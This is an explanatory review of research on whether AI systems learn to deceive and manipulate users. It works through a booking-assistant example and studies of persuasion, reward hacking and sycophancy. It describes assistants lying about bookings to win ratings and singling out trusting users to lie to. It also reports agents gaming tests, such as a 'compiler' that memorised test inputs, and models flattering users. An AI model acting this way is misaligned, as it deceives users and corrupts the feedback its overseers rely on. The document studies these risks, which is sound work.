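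### What observers can do in reply

A seller at depth 2 expects the buyer's trick. When the apple is only a step away, the seller knows that a scheming buyer would take it regardless of preference, so it ignores the choice and prices the fruits equally. But if the buyer walks to the farther fruit, the seller treats this as strong evidence that the buyer likes it. A buyer at depth 3 knows this but can make little use of it, because taking the fruit it prefers would lead to a very high price. It therefore mostly acts like the buyer at depth 1. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of greater depth level off in settings like this one.

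The skeptical seller avoids a false belief, but still doesn't find out which fruit the buyer prefers. Similarly, customers who expected the booking assistant to lie would have to distrust true confirmations as well as false ones, and would need to check with the airline.

In the simulations of *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents lost reward because they wrongly concluded that an honest partner was trying to trick them. Deep modelling also takes a lot of computation. If there are M possible models of the other agent, an agent at depth k has to solve about Mᵏ planning problems, which is 1,000 for ten models at depth 3. Alon, Schulz and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason to an average depth of about 1.6, so human raters are unlikely to protect themselves by always thinking one level deeper than the system they rate.

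They may not have to. Alon, Barnby and colleagues studied a game in which a sender receives one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver, at depth 0, assumes the sender is either selfish or making random offers. It turns down low offers from a sender it thinks is selfish, to get higher offers later, but accepts any offer from one it thinks is random, because refusing wouldn't change the next offer.

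A sender at depth 1 takes advantage of this by pretending to be random. It opens with a high offer, which a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make, then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as any other offer. The sender ends up keeping 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

The researchers then gave the receiver two checks. The first tests whether the pattern of offers is typical of any kind of sender the receiver knows, and the second tests whether the receiver's total earnings are about what that kind of sender should produce. If no known kind passes both, the receiver refuses every later offer, even though this also lowers its own earnings. It can do this without understanding the trick. A sender that knows about the checks has to make more varied and more generous offers, which shrinks the gap in earnings.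 With very strict settings, however, the receiver also punishes senders that really are random.

Airline customers could do the same kind of check by comparing the assistant's confirmations with the tickets they receive. If too many tickets were missing, they could stop using the assistant, even if they didn't know when or why it had lied. This would deter a planner whose objective included keeping customers, but not one whose only objective was the rating at the end of the chat.

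### Picking out the people who will believe a lie

Now suppose that some customers do catch the lie before they rate the assistant. A believed lie earns 0.9, a detected lie earns −1 and an honest admission earns 0.1. If q is the chance that the customer believes the lie, lying pays only when

0.9q − (1 − q) > 0.1,

which means that q has to be above about 58%.

If customers believe the lie 30% of the time on average, lying to everyone gets an average rating of −0.43 per failed call, compared with 0.1 for honesty, so a planner that can't tell customers apart will never lie. But suppose 2% of customers believe it 95% of the time. A planner that can identify them will lie only to them, raising its expected rating on those calls from 0.1 to 0.805. This adds only 0.014 to its average rating over all failed calls, and the other 98% of customers will see only honest behaviour.

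The planner has to be good at picking out the trusting customers. For the overall average to be 30%, the other customers must believe the lie about 29% of the time. Lying to a group is then worthwhile only if at least 44% of its members are trusting. If the planner recognises nine in ten trusting customers, it can mistake no more than about 2.3% of the others for trusting ones, so a rough stereotype of gullible people would be much too inaccurate.

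Williams and colleagues' 2% result looks very similar, but their model learned by reinforcement and didn't need to plan. User profiles made the gameable users easy for it to recognise. The version in which those users merely liked red is the clearest evidence that targeting doesn't require a model of anyone's beliefs. A planner that understood human psychology would have no reason to expect people who like red to be easier to manipulate, but a learner could find the pattern in the ratings.

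Williams and colleagues also removed the profiles, leaving only the users' opening messages, half of which came from gameable users. When these messages gave obvious clues, the model learned harmful behaviour faster than it had with profiles. When the clues were subtle, it had difficulty distinguishing between users after a single message, but none over two turns. A conversation can therefore supply information that a profile leaves out.

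Half the users were also gameable in the version with identical openings. In the booking example, if half of customers were trusting, the average chance of being believed would be about 62%, and lying to everyone would be worthwhile. For the same reason, mistaking ordinary users for gameable ones carried little penalty, so this test provides little evidence about whether the model could find a 2% minority without explicit cues.

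People are somewhat protected from manipulation when a model has little information about them. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its output, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. This protection is weaker when annotators talk to the model themselves, because their messages reveal something about them.

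### How well language models predict belief change

Planning to manipulate real people requires predicting how they will react. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models predict people's reactions. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK discussed an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conversations GPT-4o had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or beneficial. Before and after the conversation, people rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. Four models then read each conversation and the first rating, and predicted the second.

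| Model | Correlation with actual change | Typical error (root mean square), in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 21.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 |

The models could clearly predict some of the change in people's ratings, but not much. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average change for every person would have given a typical error of about 22. GPT-4o slightly underestimated how far people's ratings would rise, while Gemini and Llama overestimated it. Adding each person's demographics and personality scores barely helped, except with DeepSeek, whose correlation rose to 0.42. This is some evidence that a short profile isn't enough to predict how a particular person will react.

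A planner's task is also harder than this test, because the models in the study read the whole conversation, including the person's replies, while a planner has to compare messages it hasn't yet sent.

Shen and colleagues also used GPT-4o to score the conversations on nine measures from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was just 0.14. A monitor that looks for manipulative language may therefore be poor at identifying which conversations change people's minds.

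Other work suggests that models misjudge which arguments people find convincing. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used online debates in which the person who started the discussion confirmed whether a reply had changed their view. The strongest signs of a persuasive reply were the same for models and people. But the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, so a planner that relied on these models might cite an expert where an emotional story would work better.

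Developers could improve on a model's unaided judgement of which arguments will persuade. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) had language models rate arguments on features such as how interesting they were, then trained a separate statistical model to predict from those ratings which arguments would succeed. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) comes closer to an observer model. It recorded people's beliefs throughout a conversation and used the records to evaluate a simulated person with an explicit belief that changes from turn to turn. A planner could test messages on such a simulation before sending one to a real person.

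### Whether better prediction leads to more manipulation

Shen and colleagues didn't test whether the models that predicted belief change best were also the most manipulative. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. They asked OpenAI's o3 to persuade a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target didn't know four of the nine relevant facts. It would choose o3's proposal if it learned only two particular facts of those four, but a different proposal if it learned all four. o3 therefore had to leave facts out to succeed, which is close to manipulation even though everything it said could be true.

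The first target was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts. o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and valued. When it had to ask, it did no better than chance, although the program answered truthfully. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. Since the researchers controlled what o3 could see, the difference in its results is causal evidence that information about the observer helps it persuade.

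The result didn't fully carry over to human targets, whom o3 persuaded better than human persuaders did. The difference was significant only when o3 could see information about the target, but Moore and colleagues think o3 relied largely on rhetoric, which had no effect on the program. A system may be able to influence people quite well with generally effective arguments, even if it has a poor model of the person it is talking to.

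The researchers told o3 to persuade, so this experiment measured its ability to do so. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its agents misled the other player in a competitive game when set to model that player's beliefs, but the same setting also had them try to influence those beliefs, so modelling alone may not have been enough to produce the misleading signals.

Shkolnikov's experiments are more relevant to whether a model favours deception. In guessing games and simulated stock trading with two families of open models, some changes to what the recipient knew affected how strongly a model preferred a deceptive answer. In other cases, the models gave deceptive-looking answers, but changing what the recipient knew had no such effect. This suggests that an observer's knowledge can help cause language models to deceive, but not that models with a better understanding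 of observers deceive more.

Comparisons between generations of models also can't show how much manipulation depends on modelling the observer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies in simple tests that an older GPT-3 model failed, but the difference could be due to model size, training data or training method.

Studies of children provide better causal evidence. Alon, Schulz and colleagues cite one in which teaching children to reason about other people's minds led them to "deceive constantly", as well as two reviews that found only a correlation between this ability and lying. *Deceptive behaviour in autism* describes another training study, in which autistic children and adolescents became better at a game that required deception than others who had no training. But children who learn to win such a game have a reason to deceive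 while playing it, and may be no less honest elsewhere.

To test the link in language models, researchers could train one of two copies of a model to predict belief change, then give both the same reward for users' ratings. None of the studies above does this, and better prediction could either increase or reduce manipulation. In the booking example, a planner that wrongly thought customers would believe a lie 60% of the time would lie to all of them. A planner that learned the true average would stop lying until it could recognise the 2%, and would then lie only to them.

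## Whether greater capability brings more manipulation

Greater general capability could make a system manipulate people more or less, as could better prediction of beliefs. The evidence is hard to interpret partly because studies measure different things. Some measure ability, or how far a system can change people's beliefs when it tries. Others measure tendency, or how often it uses manipulative means, and others measure success, or how often those means work. A system can rate high on one and low on another. For example, an assistant might be able to write a convincing false confirmation but never do so, or it might lie constantly to customers who don't believe it.

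### Better at lying, with less to lie about

In the earlier example where some customers catch the lie, lying earns more than honesty only if the chance that a customer believes it is above about 58%. A weak assistant gets flight numbers and prices slightly wrong, so customers believe only half of its false confirmations, and honesty earns more. Customers believe a stronger assistant's false confirmations 95% of the time, so lying earns it 0.805 on average, compared with 0.1 for honesty. The stronger assistant therefore has an incentive to lie that the weak one didn't have.

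But the stronger assistant is also better at booking flights. Suppose that after 90 of every 100 failed calls, it finds the customer a seat some other way and can truthfully write "booked". That leaves only ten failures to lie about, so training will sample fewer lies and take longer to reinforce them. But lying in those ten cases earns about 0.7 more than honesty, so the optimal policy is still to lie in all of them. If the airline then gives the assistant harder trips to book, failures could become as common as before.

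Both effects appear in programming. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 30 tasks, from a small program for reading data files to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each separate feature, but not a hidden set that tested the features together. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden results because they did better on the hidden tests. But the gap grew with the size of the task. It was at most 21 percentage points on tasks that needed under 10,000 lines of code, and reached 100 points on tasks that needed over 25,000.

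Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too broad. One agent did cheat by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had simply memorised the test inputs. But a program whose features don't work together may just be the best the model could write. The result is evidence that strong models have less need to cheat, but it is weaker evidence that they are less inclined to.

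Models of similar ability can differ greatly in how often they cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% of tasks and OpenAI's o3 at 87.9%, but Opus never used a loophole, while o3 did so 11.8% of the time. Harder versions of the tasks had the same loopholes but required more honest work. On these, o3's rate rose to 19.6% and Opus's to 1.2%, and none of the 13 models cheated less. The rise for Opus is too small to mean much on its own, but a model that behaves well on tasks it finds easy may behave worse on harder ones.

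### Persuading people with more claims

The best evidence of AI models' ability to persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, leading AI models and human persuaders tried to change people's attitudes to policy questions in text conversations. The AI models moved attitudes 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics. In the fourth experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

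The researchers told the models to persuade, so these results don't show how often a model would try to change someone's mind without being told to. They also don't show that the models relied on manipulation. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

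False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People could barely tell which persuaders had made things up, and false claims were as closely associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. Rewarding a chatbot for producing that feeling would therefore give it little incentive to check its facts, and would give even a more knowledgeable model little incentive to prefer true claims.

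When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But users typically rate a chatbot soon after talking to it, when the effect is strongest.

Larger models may not be much more persuasive than smaller ones. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 study, also led by Hackenburg, in which the main influence on persuasion was how many facts a model supplied, not its size or how well it personalised its messages.

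### Manipulating more often without persuading more people

Akbulut and colleagues measured the tendency of Google's Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate separately from its success at doing so. The 10,101 participants, from the UK, the US and India, first rated a belief or preference about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. About a third then talked to the model when it had been told to use manipulative techniques, and another third when it had been given only a covert goal. The rest, the control group, read one-sided arguments on cards, so the comparison measures how much a conversation adds to one-sided information.

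Afterwards, participants gave a second rating and had two chances to act on their view. In the policy studies, for example, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. The researchers measured four outcomes: whether people strengthened their existing views, switched sides, agreed to act and committed money.

| Subject | Model compared with cards | Effect of telling the model to manipulate |
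|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More effective on three of the four outcomes, with either prompt | No significant difference |
| Finance | More effective on three of the four outcomes, with either prompt | Strengthened more existing views, but made no significant difference to switching or spending |
| Health | Made more people switch sides only when told to manipulate | Made more people switch sides |

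On health topics, the model without the instruction was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views. The researchers suggest that its safety training may have made these conversations less engaging.

Another language model measured the tendency to manipulate by searching the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't. The tested model had a covert goal in both cases, so the lower figure is not a rate of spontaneous manipulation. The instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with these cues but didn't significantly change what people believed or did.

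Some cues may work while others backfire. People moved less towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked other groups. These correlations are weak evidence about which tactics work, because the model may have turned to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

These results, like those of Shen and colleagues, suggest that manipulative language is a poor guide to influence. They may not hold across groups, since participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US on most measures. The study also tested only one model, so it can't show whether stronger models manipulate more.

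### Comparing models of different strengths

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models released since 2023. GPT-4o played users who wanted advice about purchases, politics or personal problems, and scored the conversations for 15 manipulative strategies. The four models with the highest manipulation scores were among the five strongest on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of replies. The fifth, GPT-5.4, ranked second on Arena but manipulated less than the other four. Yue and colleagues conclude that capability may increase the risk of manipulation, but that training can offset it.

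The link between capability and manipulation is less clear than it looks, because Arena measures what people like. One of the most common strategies in the conversations was a form of sycophancy, and flattering people may win a model more votes. Differences in training between newer and older models also make the link harder to interpret.

In these simulations, models that manipulated more also had much more influence over users. The correlation between manipulation and user resistance was −0.89 across averages for each model and scenario type. Akbulut and colleagues found no such consistent link with human participants. GPT-4o played the users, and its reactions may reflect assumptions about how people respond to manipulation, so the simulated result is weak evidence about real people.

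A single ranking of models may also mislead. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six environments. Across the first five environments, the average correlation between the models' rankings was only 0.055. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling products.

The researchers varied whether the prompt forbade or permitted manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how hard it was to succeed without manipulation.

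| Environment | Opportunity for manipulation | What made the most difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstate how much it values the tokens it is dividing with another agent | The penalty for lying |
| Village | Take from a common fund while contributing little | Whether the prompt permitted manipulation |
| Inbox | Hide emails on a topic that its instructions discourage | Whether the prompt permitted manipulation |
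| Debate | Argue for a false claim | How far the jurors already disagreed |
| Sales | Hide a product's defects | The quality of the product |
| Committee | Rate a favoured candidate too highly | The quality of the candidates |

Zaman and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing manipulation about a system's own actions or intentions, as in the first three environments, from manipulation about facts, as in the last three. Incentives or permission mattered more in the first group, and difficulty in the second. They predicted the inbox result before running that test, which gives their explanation some support. But a statistical test that allowed for the small number of environments didn't clearly confirm the division (p = 0.106). The grouping is also debatable, since an agent that overstates how much it values something is arguably misstating a fact.

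The sales results fit the booking example. A seller can answer questions honestly and still make the sale if the product is good, but not if it's defective. A more capable seller might find other honest ways to close the sale, but it can't repair the product. Similarly, even a highly skilled booking assistant can't find a seat if every flight is full.

Bargaining results hint that greater capability makes models more responsive to incentives. When the penalty for lying was larger than anything the model could gain, five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without this kind of reasoning, lied nearly as often as before. If reasoning explains the difference, more capable models may be more likely both to lie when it benefits them and to stop when it doesn't, but one model without such reasoning is too few to establish this.

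The researchers also argue that merely telling a model that something will affect its performance score changes little. That was true on average in the inbox environment, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded to such statements about as strongly as to permission.

All these tests supply the goal or incentive at run time, and none traces what a model's training had rewarded.

### Larger models and longer training

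Studies of sycophancy disagree about the effect of model size. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work by Perez and colleagues in which larger models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found the opposite among small models that process images and text, with a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy. In *SyPS* (2026), the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to social cues in the prompt, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely. Size seems to matter less than training, or at least too little to predict a model's behaviour.

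Yao and colleagues found that when a user objected and suggested another answer, most models trained further after pretraining gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A larger model may therefore not resist pressure better just because it knows more and is surer of its answers.

More training doesn't have a uniform effect either. In Yang and colleagues' tests, SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers 65.9% of the time after pretraining but only 42.6% of the time in its released version. Over the same stages, its agreement with users' opinions rose from 71.4% to 91.7%, so a developer who measured only one of these behaviors would get the wrong idea about the other.

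Training on a reward that models can game has a more consistent effect. Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating carried over from puzzles to programming problems in all three models they compared. On the programming problems, the cheating rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which specialises in programming, rose from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size, reached only 17% after the same training. Skill at programming may have made cheating easier to learn, though the models differed in other ways too.

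Only a few experiments bear on how capability affects what models learn from changing people's beliefs or preferences. Williams and colleagues found that Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour, which suggests that moderate increases in size don't prevent it. In Krueger and colleagues' recommender simulation, population-based training caused extra change in users' interests only above 60% accuracy. This could mean that a recommender has to predict users fairly well before it can benefit from changing them. Neither experiment separates the effect of being better at manipulation from the effect of needing it less. To do that, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same gameable ratings, using tasks equally hard for each model to do honestly.
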